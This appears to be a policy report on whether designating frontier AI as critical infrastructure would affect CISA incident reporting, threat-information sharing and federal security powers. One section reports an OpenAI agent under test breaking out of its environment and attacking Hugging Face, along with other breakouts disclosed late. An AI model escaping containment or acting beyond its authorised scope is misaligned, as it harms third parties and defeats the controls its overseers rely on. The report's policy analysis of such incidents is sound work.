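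The industry criteria also cover smaller companies. For IT, they include knowingly supplying hardware, software or services to the federal government, and selling or maintaining software with privileged access to computers or networks. Another criterion applies to defence contractors that must already report cyber incidents to the military.

CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to Mondaq (2026). The law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*, puts the total cost of compliance at about $1.4 billion. CISA chose a broad group of companies because Congress had already limited the kinds of incident it could require them to report. It expected that narrowing both the companies and the incidents would leave it with too few reports to spot trends.

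OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly qualify, because they are probably in the IT sector and are far above the size limits for software businesses, which are tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue. A laboratory of any size would also qualify under the industry criteria if it sells to federal agencies. It might also qualify if its AI agents can change settings on a customer's computers and CISA considers the agents privileged software.

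The proposal might not cover a small laboratory with a valuable model. A well-funded new company might train a powerful model before it had sold anything or hired many people. If it also had no government contracts, it might not have to report the theft of the model's weights.

CISA's reasoning would support covering such a company. Congress told the agency to consider how much harm an attack on a company could do and how likely attackers, including foreign countries, were to target it. CISA wrote that a company could qualify because it "maintains sensitive intellectual property" whose compromise could damage national or economic security. Model weights fit that description well, but none of the proposed criteria would cover a company solely because it holds sensitive intellectual property.

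### Would designation add coverage?

For a large laboratory, designation could only remove doubt about whether CIRCIA covers it. The only weak point in the case for coverage is whether the laboratory is in the IT sector. Recognising AI as a subsector of IT would settle this.

Designating AI as a separate sector might not make developers report incidents under CIRCIA. The law covers organisations in a critical infrastructure sector "as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21", the 2013 directive that President Biden replaced in 2024. If the President added an AI sector in a new memorandum, CIRCIA would still refer to the 2013 list of 16 sectors. When one law refers to another by name, courts often take it to mean the version in force when Congress wrote the reference, and they might treat a presidential directive the same way.

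A new AI sector would come from a different document, issued after President Obama's 2013 directive had lost its force. A company that belonged only to that sector would therefore have a good argument that it did not have to report until Congress amended CIRCIA, even though the directive allowed for changes to the sectors and Congress may have expected the list to grow. CISA could not fix this in its final rule, because a rule cannot cover companies that the statute leaves out.

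Few laboratories could use this argument, because they would still make software and fit the description of the IT sector. A laboratory might claim that the President had moved it out of the IT sector, but he could prevent that by stating that AI developers belong to both sectors.

CIRCIA's coverage is more doubtful for companies that don't clearly fit an existing sector, such as a landlord that leases data centre buildings to AI companies. Designation might be expected to add these companies, but they would have the strongest argument that CIRCIA did not apply to them. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects a presidential memorandum to bring its proposed AI sector under CIRCIA, which may be too optimistic for this part of the industry.

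### The final rule is late and could be narrower

Congress gave CISA 18 months from the proposal to publish a final rule, so it was due in October 2025. In August 2025, the agency set a new target of May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026*, 2025).

The law firm Wiley blamed opposition from industry in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Companies had objected to the number of organisations covered, the overlap with other reporting rules and the amount of sensitive information they would have to hand over. They also warned that CISA would receive a flood of reports on minor incidents.

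CISA planned online town halls for March and early April 2026 to hear more from industry. A shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security then disrupted the schedule, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The town halls were over by July 3, when the administration published a new target of September for the final rule (Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026)).

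CISA missed that target too. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, and the review was still pending on November 11, according to MeriTalk (2026). National Law Review (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, but its article presents the terms of the 2024 proposal as if they were final. The text of the final rule is not public. In October, Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* said it was unclear how much CISA had changed the proposal.

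The most important change for AI developers would be to limit the rule to owners and operators of critical infrastructure, as a number of commenters had asked. CISA rejected this in 2024, saying that Congress had chosen broader wording and that the agency needed more reports than such a small group would provide. If CISA has since accepted the limit, a laboratory would have to report only if its models or computer systems met the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure. Designation would not prove that they did, but it would make it much easier for CISA to argue that they did. Designation could therefore determine whether some laboratories had to report at all.

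CISA may also have reduced the overlap with other rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone to fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Under the 2024 proposal, a company could satisfy CIRCIA by reporting to another agency, if that agency required similar information in a similar time and had an agreement with CISA. A laboratory with military contracts might then be able to file one report instead of two.

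### What counts as a reportable incident?

The 2024 proposal is still the best guide to which incidents AI developers would have to report. An incident must actually jeopardise information or a computer system "without lawful authority". It must also lead to at least one of these results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's systems, meaning that outsiders can see, alter or block what they should not;
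- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of the company's operations;
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
- unauthorised access to its systems or private information through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider.

A company would not have to report failed attacks, or accidents during tests that the system's owner requested. It also would not have to report a threat to disrupt a system unless the attacker carried it out, but it would have to report any ransom it paid.

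### A foreign state copies model weights

The laboratory would almost certainly have to report this. Copying the weights is a loss of confidentiality, and whether that loss is substantial depends partly on the type, amount and sensitivity of the data. The weights of a leading model are among the most sensitive files a laboratory has. CISA's examples of incidents that would probably qualify also include deliberately removing sensitive data without permission, such as by downloading it to a flash drive.

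A developer could have to report the theft of a model even if the model kept working. Theft alone does not meet the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, but it can easily meet the proposed definition of a reportable incident. This would apply whether the thief was a spy, a criminal or an employee, which the developer might not know by the three-day reporting deadline.

If the thief got in through the laboratory's cloud provider, the laboratory would still have to report. Any unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider counts, even without evidence that the intruder took anything. The provider would have to file its own report only if it was a covered entity and had itself suffered a substantial incident.

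It is less clear when the laboratory would have to report. The 72 hours start only once it reasonably believes that a theft has happened, and a careful spy may leave few traces. A laboratory with poor monitoring might never detect a theft, and so never have to report one. It is also unclear whether smaller thefts would count, such as the theft of an old model's weights or of notes on how the laboratory trains new models, because the proposal does not set a threshold for how valuable stolen data must be.

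### A rival extracts a model's abilities through mass queries

Developers probably would not have to report a distillation attack, because the rival sends questions through the same channels as any other customer and receives the kind of answers the model is built to give.

The rival may have broken the laboratory's terms of service, but it is not clear that doing so jeopardises information "without lawful authority". CISA's proposed definition of a "cybersecurity threat" excludes acts that only violate a consumer term of service. That definition doesn't determine which incidents are reportable, but it suggests that CISA was thinking mainly of break-ins.

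The best argument for reporting is that the standard definition of confidentiality, which CISA uses, includes protecting proprietary information. A model's abilities are arguably a laboratory's most valuable property, and a rival that opened thousands of accounts under false names had no real permission to use the service. But the rival has not seen any confidential files. It built a model with similar abilities from answers the laboratory sent it, so it is hard to say which information on the laboratory's systems it compromised.

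If the rival used stolen passwords to get into customers' accounts, the laboratory might have to report the break-in. If the queries overloaded the service and kept other customers out for long enough, it might have to report the disruption. If the model's answers revealed other customers' private data, the incident would look much more like an ordinary breach.

Designation would not close this gap, even though distillation is one of the threats that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a new AI sector to address. CISA might not be able to close it either, because Congress set minimum requirements for a reportable incident that CISA can raise but not lower. Laboratories could still report distillation voluntarily.

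### An AI agent under test breaks into another company

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to CNA, OpenAI and other AI companies later disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. Independent researchers discovered some of the breakouts first.

Under the proposed rule, the company that experiences an incident has to report it. In a case like this one, that would be the victim, if it was a covered entity. A platform for sharing AI models would probably be in the IT sector, but a small one might not be covered, because it might be below the size limit and meet none of the industry criteria. The exclusion for authorised tests would not apply to the victim's systems, because the victim had not asked for a test.

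The developer might have no duty to report. It had started the agent and authorised the test, so it is not obvious that the agent acted "without lawful authority" on the developer's own network. One could still argue that the breakout was also an incident there, since the agent got past controls meant to contain it. But the exclusion might also apply to the developer's systems, because it covers an authorised security test that accidentally causes real damage. CISA's examples involve contractors and security researchers, and it is unclear how the exclusion would apply to software that goes beyond its instructions.

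The developer would have a clearer duty to report if the agent had seriously damaged the developer's own network or exposed its confidential data to outsiders. Otherwise, the developer would probably not have to report the incident, even if it was the first to realise what had happened.

CISA might learn about the attack from the victim, which would have to identify the suspected attacker if it could. But the victim might not know that a laboratory's test was responsible. CISA's power to demand information would be of limited use against the developer, because it is meant for companies that may have failed to make a required report.

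Other companies might have to report too. If an agent broke into a platform that stored other companies' data and read their private files, each covered customer would have suffered unauthorised access through a compromised supplier. A single escaped agent could therefore lead to reports from many companies but not from the one that built it.

### A model service fails for a day

Whether anyone has to report a failure depends on its cause. The first item on CISA's list of incidents likely to be reportable is an attack that floods a service with traffic and keeps customers out "for an extended period of time". CISA does not define an extended period, but it contrasts such an attack with one that takes down a public website for a few minutes. If an attack kept customers out of a major model for a full day, that would probably be long enough.

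A faulty update or a power cut would not count, because nobody had acted without lawful authority. If the laboratory did not know the cause, it would have to report once it reasonably believed that an unlawful act might have caused the failure. Engineers might suspect an attack in the first few hours and later find an ordinary bug, so the laboratory would need to decide early who had the authority to file a report.

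These rules limit what CISA would learn about the country's dependence on AI. It might receive a report about a one-day attack on a model that few essential services used, but not about a week-long software failure that disrupted hospitals. The software failure would be better evidence on whether frontier AI is critical infrastructure.

Several companies might have to report the same attack. If attackers disabled a laboratory's cloud provider, the laboratory would report its own loss of service, and the provider would report separately if it qualified. The laboratory's customers might have to report as well. CISA gives the example of a hospital that cannot operate because of a ransomware attack on the company that supplies its medical records software. A hospital that depended as heavily on an AI model would be in the same position, but one that could quickly switch to another model might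 not be disrupted enough to have to report.

### National standards for AI incidents

CIRCIA deals with attacks on companies, so it is poorly suited to harm that a developer's own system does to others. The Trump administration is working on separate national standards that might cover such harm. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead and vice chair of President Trump's AI advisory task force, described progress on them when the task force met on November 12, 2026, according to an administration statement that CNA reported. The standards would have AI developers report safety incidents and exchange cybersecurity information.

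The task force also discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure companies to disclose weaknesses and attacks, particularly attacks that use AI, without fear of legal consequences. An AI developer might be involved both as a victim of such attacks and as the maker of the model used in them.

CNA's account of the statement does not define a safety incident or give a deadline for reporting one, and it is unclear whether the standards would be voluntary. A group of advisers cannot impose a duty on companies by itself, so the administration would need an agency with suitable powers or a new law from Congress to make the standards binding.

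The standards could apply without designation, because the government could define AI developers by the models they train rather than by their sector. If the standards required developers to report when their agents attacked other companies, they would fill the biggest gap in CIRCIA for frontier AI. They could also add a second set of forms and deadlines for some incidents, the kind of overlap companies have complained about since 2024.

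## Would government and developers share more threat information?

Designation would probably lead to a little more sharing, because it would give a federal agency the job of talking to frontier AI developers. It would not remove the main legal obstacles, and officials still could not give classified intelligence to people without security clearances. It would also add little legal protection for companies that share information, because existing laws mostly cover AI developers already. The most important of these, the 2015 information-sharing law, was due to expire on December 11, 2026, and in early December there was no sign that Congress had renewed it.

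Threat information can go from the government to developers, from developers to the government, or between developers, and each flow has its own legal obstacle.

| Flow | Main legal obstacle | What already helps | What designation would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence from the government to developers | Classification | Clearances for company staff, and unclassified warnings | An agency with a duty to sponsor clearances and pass on warnings |
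| Incident data from developers to the government | Lawsuits, regulators and public disclosure | The 2015 law, and a CISA programme that keeps submissions confidential | A stronger claim to use the CISA programme |
| Warnings between competing developers | Competition law | The 2015 law | No new legal protection, but perhaps a place to meet |

### Intelligence from the government

An intelligence agency might learn from an informant that a foreign state plans to steal a laboratory's model weights. Warning the laboratory could expose the informant, so the agency may classify the information. Officials can then share it only with people who have a security clearance and need it for their work, and designation does not change either requirement.

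Employees of private companies can get security clearances, but only if a federal agency sponsors them. President Obama set up a programme for this in 2010, with DHS in charge. In Executive Order 13636 (2013), he told DHS to speed up clearances for the staff of critical infrastructure owners, starting with the companies on the section 9 list. CISA's list of systemically important entities has since replaced that list, and a developer on it would have a good claim to priority.

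A laboratory in the IT sector can already ask CISA to sponsor staff for security clearances, and one with classified defence contracts should have cleared staff anyway. Designation would matter more to a laboratory that had no such contracts or had lost them.

But clearances are of limited help. A security chief who hears a classified warning cannot repeat the details to engineers who lack clearances, and foreign citizens, who do much of the research at American AI laboratories, generally cannot get them. An unclassified version that leaves out the source is often more useful, and the 2015 law already requires federal agencies to produce such versions where they can. An agency that knew the AI industry well would be better at judging which details engineers need. This is probably the best argument that designation would improve the flow of intelligence.

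But existing sectors are getting fewer warnings than they used to. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, described a drop in CISA's alerts in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He attributed the drop to lower "staffing and dollars" for cybersecurity across the government.

### Incident data from developers

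A developer that tells CISA about an attack may worry that customers will sue, that a regulator will use the information against it, or that a journalist will obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. The 2015 law reduces all three risks.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is a technical detail of a threat, such as an address an attacker uses or a method of getting past a security control. A defensive measure is a tool or technique for detecting or blocking a threat. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists protections including limits on liability, an exemption from public disclosure and safeguards for legal privilege. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through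 September 2026* also lists protections covering how regulators use the information. Before sharing, companies must remove personal details unrelated to the threat.

The law also protects companies that monitor their own networks for attackers, which CNA notes might otherwise break rules on wiretapping or surveillance.

Designation would not change this protection, because the law already covers private companies in general. OpenAI has the same protection as a power company. The law protects the act of sharing, not the conduct behind the incident. If a developer's agent broke into another company, the developer could safely send CISA the technical details, but the victim could still sue over the damage.

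A full account of an incident also contains much more than technical indicators. A laboratory might want to explain which weights a thief took, how its staff missed the theft and which weaknesses it had not yet fixed. It could share this through the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which Congress created in 2002 and CISA runs. The laboratory would send the information voluntarily, with a written request for protection, and CISA would check whether it qualifies.

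If it does, federal and state agencies cannot release it under public records laws, and nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. An official who leaks it can go to prison. Congress and criminal investigators can still see it, and a regulator can act on the same facts if it learns them elsewhere. Unlike the 2015 law, this one does not expire. It does not cover the reports that CIRCIA will require, which have their own protections.

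Designation could make a difference here, because the information must concern the security of critical infrastructure or of a "protected system". The 2002 law uses Congress's 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, so a developer would have to argue that losing its models would be debilitating. It could also argue that its model is a protected system, which includes any service or computer system that directly or indirectly affects the viability of a critical facility. A model that helps run a power grid might qualify, but an experimental one that nobody uses probably would not. A presidential decision that AI is critical infrastructure would make CISA more likely to accept the first argument.

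### Warnings between competitors

Suppose Anthropic finds that a foreign company has opened thousands of fake accounts to copy its model through distillation. OpenAI and Google would benefit from knowing how Anthropic spotted the accounts and which payment details they used. But lawyers worry that rivals who discuss their customers could break competition law, especially if the rivals then all refuse to serve the same ones.

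Roll Call reports that the 2015 law's liability protections also apply when companies share threat indicators "with each other", and that they extend to antitrust law. The companies don't need to be in the same critical infrastructure sector, or in any such sector.

The law is poorly suited to distillation, though. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes acts that only violate consumer terms of service, an exclusion that CISA copied into its proposed CIRCIA rule. The law also does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. A list of suspected fake accounts is arguably a customer list, so a cautious laboratory might share the foreign company's methods but not the names.

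Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but he would "absolutely" like Congress to add definitions for distillation attacks. Only Congress can add them, and designating AI as critical infrastructure would not change the law's definitions.

Without the 2015 law, developers could still warn one another. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. But a policy statement gives less certainty than a statute, and developers also have commercial reasons to stay quiet. A developer that warns others about a successful theft reveals to competitors, and perhaps their customers, that its security failed.

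### Has Congress renewed the 2015 law?

The law was still in force in early December 2026, but only through a series of short extensions. It first expired on September 30, 2025. On November 12, Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, in the bill that ended a government shutdown. It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed an extension on February 3 that ran to the end of September. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that this extension was retroactive to the original expiry. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported the latest extension, to December 11.

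Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has been the main obstacle to a long renewal. He told Roll Call that he would support one only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, sponsored two bills to extend the law through fiscal 2035, but Paul did not let either advance.

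Supporters have tried to bypass Paul through the annual defence bill. The House version would extend the law through 2035, and 35 business associations urged Congress on November 1 to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The provision would also add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure to the law. Designation could then have a role that it lacks today, depending on how the final text used those definitions.

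By early December the defence bill was in trouble, mainly because of disputes over the Iran war and military spending. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering attaching the bill to the next stopgap funding bill, which Congress also had to pass by December 11. Another short extension of the 2015 law seems most likely, since Congress has used funding bills for every extension so far. A longer extension may be easier to pass from January, when Republicans lose control of the Senate and Paul loses the committee chair.

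Short lapses seem to do limited harm to companies that already share information. Daniel said he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or sharing more. AI developers are only beginning to set up information-sharing arrangements, so they may be more affected than banks or power companies.

### Why the end of CIPAC mattered

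The 2015 law protects the exchange of technical data. For nearly twenty years, companies and officials held broader conversations about risks and plans through CIPAC, which DHS created in 2006 as the legal framework for the sector councils. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes two councils in each sector, one of companies and trade associations and one of government bodies, which the lead agency and DHS co-chaired.

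CIPAC's main legal benefit was an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. When federal officials seek advice from a group of outsiders, that law generally requires them to announce the meeting, let the public attend, balance the group's membership and keep public records. A water company could hardly describe an unrepaired weakness in public. Congress had given DHS the power to exempt its advisory committees, and successive secretaries used it for CIPAC.

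In March 2025 DHS Secretary Kristi Noem ended CIPAC. According to Smart Cities Dive, the department offered little explanation beyond saying that the framework was not flexible enough for modern threats. Individual companies could still talk to CISA, and channels such as the National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center stayed open, but the sector councils could no longer meet officials privately to give joint advice.

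Some industries then shared less with the government. The oil and gas industry stopped giving it the findings of the industry's cyber working group, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). Representatives of several other industries said they had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with officials. These accounts come from the companies, and nobody appears to have measured whether the reduced sharing made any attack worse. But they suggest that companies in designated sectors will hold back information when they don't trust the setting in which they would share it.

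### How ANCHOR-CI differs

DHS replaced CIPAC with ANCHOR-CI on July 1, 2026. CISA manages the new system, which has four kinds of council:

- sector councils, which continue the old pairs of industry and government councils;
- cross-sector councils, for threats and dependencies that affect several sectors;
- industry councils, for industries that span several sectors;
- regional councils, for the risks of a particular area.

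The industry councils weaken the case for an AI sector, because CISA can now create a council for an industry that has no sector or subsector. CIPAC served the owners and operators of the sectors in NSM-22, according to a 2024 DHS notice, so an industry needed a sector or subsector to get its own council. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, former CISA official Kelly Murray names cloud providers, data centre operators and "advanced technology firms" as companies that have lacked a natural home. Frontier developers fit that description well. CISA could also put them in a cross-sector council on AI threats with hospitals and power companies, an idea that a former CISA employee raised in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*. There is no public sign that CISA has created either kind of council for AI.

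CISA also has more control over who takes part. Industries used to choose their own representatives, but now lead agencies can recommend members and CISA's director makes the final decision. This could help a small AI laboratory if the large companies on a council want to keep it out. It could also make companies less candid, since the director can also remove members. FDD wants CISA to publish its eligibility rules and explain its choices.

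The meetings can stay private because DHS exempted all of ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, though DHS can still choose to open some. In January an anonymous former DHS official expected more public meetings and transcripts than under CIPAC, according to CyberScoop's *Sources*. Like CIPAC's exemption, this one does not cover the Freedom of Information Act, so a developer that hands over a document at a meeting would still need the protection of the 2015 law or the 2002 programme.

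ANCHOR-CI will run for two years, and DHS can renew it for two years at a time without limit. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, told Smart Cities Dive that the limited term concerned her. But DHS also renewed CIPAC's charter every two years, most recently in September 2024. Noem ended CIPAC six months later, so a secretary who changes course is a greater risk to companies than the expiry date.

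### Are the legal protections weaker?

Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections, and quotes complaints from the information-sharing centres for health care and water. FDD, however, reports that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

The unnamed official who spoke to CyberScoop in January said that the 2015 law covers only "one to one" conversations between a company and the government, whereas CIPAC protected a company that spoke to many agencies and companies at once. This seems to understate the 2015 law, which also covers sharing between companies, and may overstate the protection CIPAC gave. The statute behind both systems lets DHS exempt a committee from open-meeting rules but does not give members immunity from lawsuits.

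CIPAC's "liability shield" was therefore probably the privacy of its meetings, which made it less likely that a company's remarks would reach a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer. If so, ANCHOR-CI offers much the same protection as long as DHS keeps sensitive meetings closed. Companies may still hesitate until CISA writes detailed rules, because Murray says the notice leaves out many of the procedures in CIPAC's charter. An AI sector council would meet under the same rules as the others, so developers would still face this uncertainty after designation.

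### Can CISA's director add a company to a sector?

Matt Hayden, the former assistant secretary of homeland security, said that ANCHOR-CI lets the director add individual companies to existing sectors. Smart Cities Dive and Murray, in their accounts of the DHS notice, describe a narrower power that lets CISA appoint additional members to the councils as it sees fit.

The director could therefore give Anthropic a seat on the IT sector's advisory council even if the existing members had not voted for it. A seat would give a developer access to officials and closed meetings, but it would not by itself place the developer in the sector, make it a covered entity under CIRCIA, or show that its models are critical infrastructure.

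### Channels that don't need designation

AI developers already have several ways to share threat information, and none of them requires a new sector.

The White House set up a coordination group in July 2026 to bring developers together with providers of essential services. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which may be part of the same effort, deals with software flaws that AI models discover. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it, and developers and infrastructure companies take part voluntarily, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Officials confirm that the flaws are real, remove duplicate reports and help software makers release fixes. Developers therefore help defend other organisations, but the clearinghouse does little to protect their own models from theft.

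The April 2026 memorandum on distillation from the White House's science office comes closer to what developers need. Agencies can act on it now because it concerns companies that build frontier models, whatever their sector. But a memorandum cannot change antitrust law or the definitions in the 2015 law, and a later administration could drop it. A lead agency with a permanent duty to the AI industry might sustain the work longer.

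The sharing centre for AI that the White House ordered in 2025 has made less progress. President Trump's AI Action Plan called for DHS to lead it and spread warnings about AI security across the critical infrastructure sectors, but by December 2026 there was no public sign that it had opened. Designation might speed it up by making one agency answerable for the delay, but the government has not needed a new sector to start such a centre. In 2015, President Obama encouraged companies to form sharing groups around any common interest, even across sectors.

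Developers also have their own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses specific to frontier AI. It is the most natural place for one laboratory to warn another about distillation or a new way of stealing weights. Because it is a private body, it cannot give members classified intelligence or make a laboratory join. Outsiders have little way to judge how much its members share.

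These channels lack a single federal office that knows the developers and deals with all of their security problems. The White House's AI task force has not filled that gap. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that the group did not include CISA, and that experts thought the agency's absence could hamper the group's work with critical infrastructure operators. If the President designated AI and put CISA in charge, he would bring the agency back into that work. He could get much the same result by adding CISA to the task force and having it set up an industry council for AI under ANCHOR-CI.

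## Would designation let the government inspect or order security measures?

Designation would not let a federal agency inspect an AI laboratory or order it to guard its model weights better. The government can give security orders to power companies and pipeline operators because Congress passed laws that allow it, but Congress has passed no such law for frontier AI. The closest power the government has is in the Defense Production Act, and that power does not depend on whether AI is a critical infrastructure sector.

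Much of what developers need against foreign spies is help, such as intelligence, staff vetting and secure hardware, rather than orders. In June 2026 President Trump told agencies to offer much of that help to willing companies, without designating AI.

### Which powers depend on designation?

Few of the powers that supporters or statutes connect with critical infrastructure depend on a new AI sector.

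| Power | What it would mean for an AI developer | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A lead agency for AI | Officials would study the industry's risks and draft security requirements | Designation |
| Sanctions for disrupting a critical infrastructure sector | The Treasury could freeze a foreign attacker's assets | Being in a listed sector, and the IT sector is probably enough |
| Sanctions for stealing trade secrets | The same | Existing law |
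| CISA's vulnerability subpoena | CISA could find out who owns an exposed server | Existing law |
| Defense Production Act | The President could put government orders first and collect information | Existing law, if Congress has renewed it |
| Voluntary testing | Agencies could test a model before release | The developer's consent |
| Contract terms | A laboratory that sells to the government could have to meet security conditions | Existing law and a contract |
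| Security inspections of any laboratory | Officials could enter, examine records and test defences | A new law |
| Binding security standards | An agency could punish a laboratory for weak protection | A new law |
| Emergency orders | An agency could make a laboratory disconnect a system | A new law |

### CISA's subpoena power

CISA has a narrow power to issue subpoenas to find the owners of vulnerable computer systems. It may spot a weakness in a machine on the internet without knowing whose machine it is. CISA's *CY2022 Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Year in Review* (2023) explains that privacy law generally stops internet providers from naming the customer without legal process, such as a subpoena.

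CISA's subpoena power comes from a section of the U.S. Code, *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*. Before issuing a subpoena, CISA's director must have found a specific weakness in a system connected to the internet, have reason to believe that the weakness relates to critical infrastructure, and be unable to identify the system's owner. Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems. The section doesn't mention the list of critical infrastructure sectors.

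CISA typically sends the subpoena to the internet provider. According to its *Subpoena Process*, CISA can demand only the customer's name, address, type and length of service, and a phone number or other identifier. CISA then has seven days to warn the owner. The owner can ignore the warning. CISA's *Responding to Notice of a Subpoena* says the agency "does not require" anyone to fix the problem.

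CISA could already use this subpoena power if it found an exposed server at a cloud company and did not know that the server belonged to an AI laboratory. Designation would make it easier to argue that the server related to critical infrastructure. But CISA already knows how to contact OpenAI, and it would learn nothing from a subpoena about how a laboratory protects its model weights.

### The Defense Production Act

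Americans for Responsible Innovation wants designation to let a lead agency "coordinate authorities" such as the Defense Production Act. The President already holds these powers. The act serves the "national defense", which Congress defined to include protecting critical infrastructure. The act's own definition of critical infrastructure is close to the one from 2001 and doesn't refer to the list of sectors. Designation would give the President a useful argument for invoking the act, but the military's use of AI already gives him one.

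The Defense Production Act lets the President use loans to increase production, set up voluntary agreements with industry, and make companies put defence orders ahead of other customers, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). A developer might use a priority order to get scarce secure hardware sooner. None of these powers is an obvious basis for telling a laboratory to change its passwords or screen its staff.

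Section 705 of the act lets the President demand reports and inspect a company's records and premises when needed to administer the act. President Biden relied on the act in his 2023 order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and how they protected their weights, although AI was not a critical infrastructure sector then either. President Trump revoked the order at the start of his second term, which ended the reporting duty but left the act unchanged.

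In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic during their dispute over military use of Claude. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that the government had never used the act to make a company supply a product it considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. An order to adopt particular security measures might face a legal challenge on similar grounds.

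Most of the act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, and Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill to extend the act by five years from that date. Anyone relying on those powers in December 2026 would first have to check that Congress had renewed them. Section 705 keeps the inspection power in force for two years after the act lapses, though presumably only to finish work under the act. Some provisions never expire, as Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes. One covers voluntary agreements, which can protect rivals from antitrust claims when they cooperate under government supervision. AI developers might find such agreements useful for sharing warnings about distillation.

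### Sanctions on foreign attackers

The case that designation matters is slightly stronger for sanctions. Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in 2015 and later presidents kept with changes, lets the Treasury freeze the assets of people behind serious cyberattacks from abroad. One ground for sanctions is disrupting the services of an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector. In January 2025 the Treasury used the order against a Chinese company that it linked to hacks of American telecommunications companies.

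The order took its list of sectors from PPD-21, as CIRCIA did, so a laboratory in the IT sector would already be covered, but a new AI sector might not be at first. The President can add a sector to the order more easily than to CIRCIA, because he can amend an executive order himself.

The order also has a separate ground for sanctioning the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage or private gain, whatever the victim's sector. That fits a company that steals weights to build a rival product. It fits less well if a foreign army steals them for its own use, though officials could argue that the army's suppliers would profit. A January 2023 law also requires sanctions on foreigners who carry out significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security. If weights were stolen, the obstacle to sanctions would more often be proving who did it than finding a legal basis.

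### Orders to the electric grid

The Secretary of Energy can give emergency security orders under section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in December 2015. The President must first declare in writing a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack, a physical attack or a solar storm. The Secretary can then order power companies to take the measures he considers necessary to protect or restore critical parts of the grid. An order lasts up to 15 days, and he can renew it while the emergency continues.

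The law also protects companies if obeying an order makes them break other electricity rules, and it gives them a way to recover their costs. Officials must, where they can, give the companies' key staff temporary access to classified information about the emergency.

Energy had been a critical infrastructure sector for about twelve years before the Secretary got this power, so designation did not create it. Section 215A defines its own scope instead of using the sector list. It covers parts of the main power network whose loss would "negatively affect" security, the economy or public health. That is a lower standard than the "debilitating" harm in the 2001 definition.

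Outside emergencies, a 2005 law requires power companies to follow security standards. An industry body writes the standards, a federal commission approves them, and companies that break them can face fines.

Section 202(c) of the same act lets the Energy Department order power plants to run during emergencies, including shortages. In May 2025 the department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open past its owner's planned closing date, and it later renewed the order. AI developers could reasonably worry that an agency would interpret its emergency powers over them just as broadly.

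### Orders to pipelines

The TSA's power over pipelines comes from the 2001 law that created the agency. When the TSA decides that transport security requires a directive, it can issue one immediately, without the usual public comment period. The directive expires after 90 days unless a board of officials from several departments ratifies it.

In July 2021, two months after its first directive in response to the Colonial Pipeline attack, the TSA issued a second that ordered pipeline companies to adopt specific defences against ransomware. Companies complained that the measures were too rigid for their equipment. A year later the TSA rewrote the directive to require results, such as stopping an intruder in the office network from reaching the pipeline's controls. Each company now proposes its own methods, gets the TSA's approval, and has to show its records on request.

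The directives apply to about 100 companies whose pipelines the TSA considers critical. The TSA chose those companies itself, and many others in the same sector don't have to comply.

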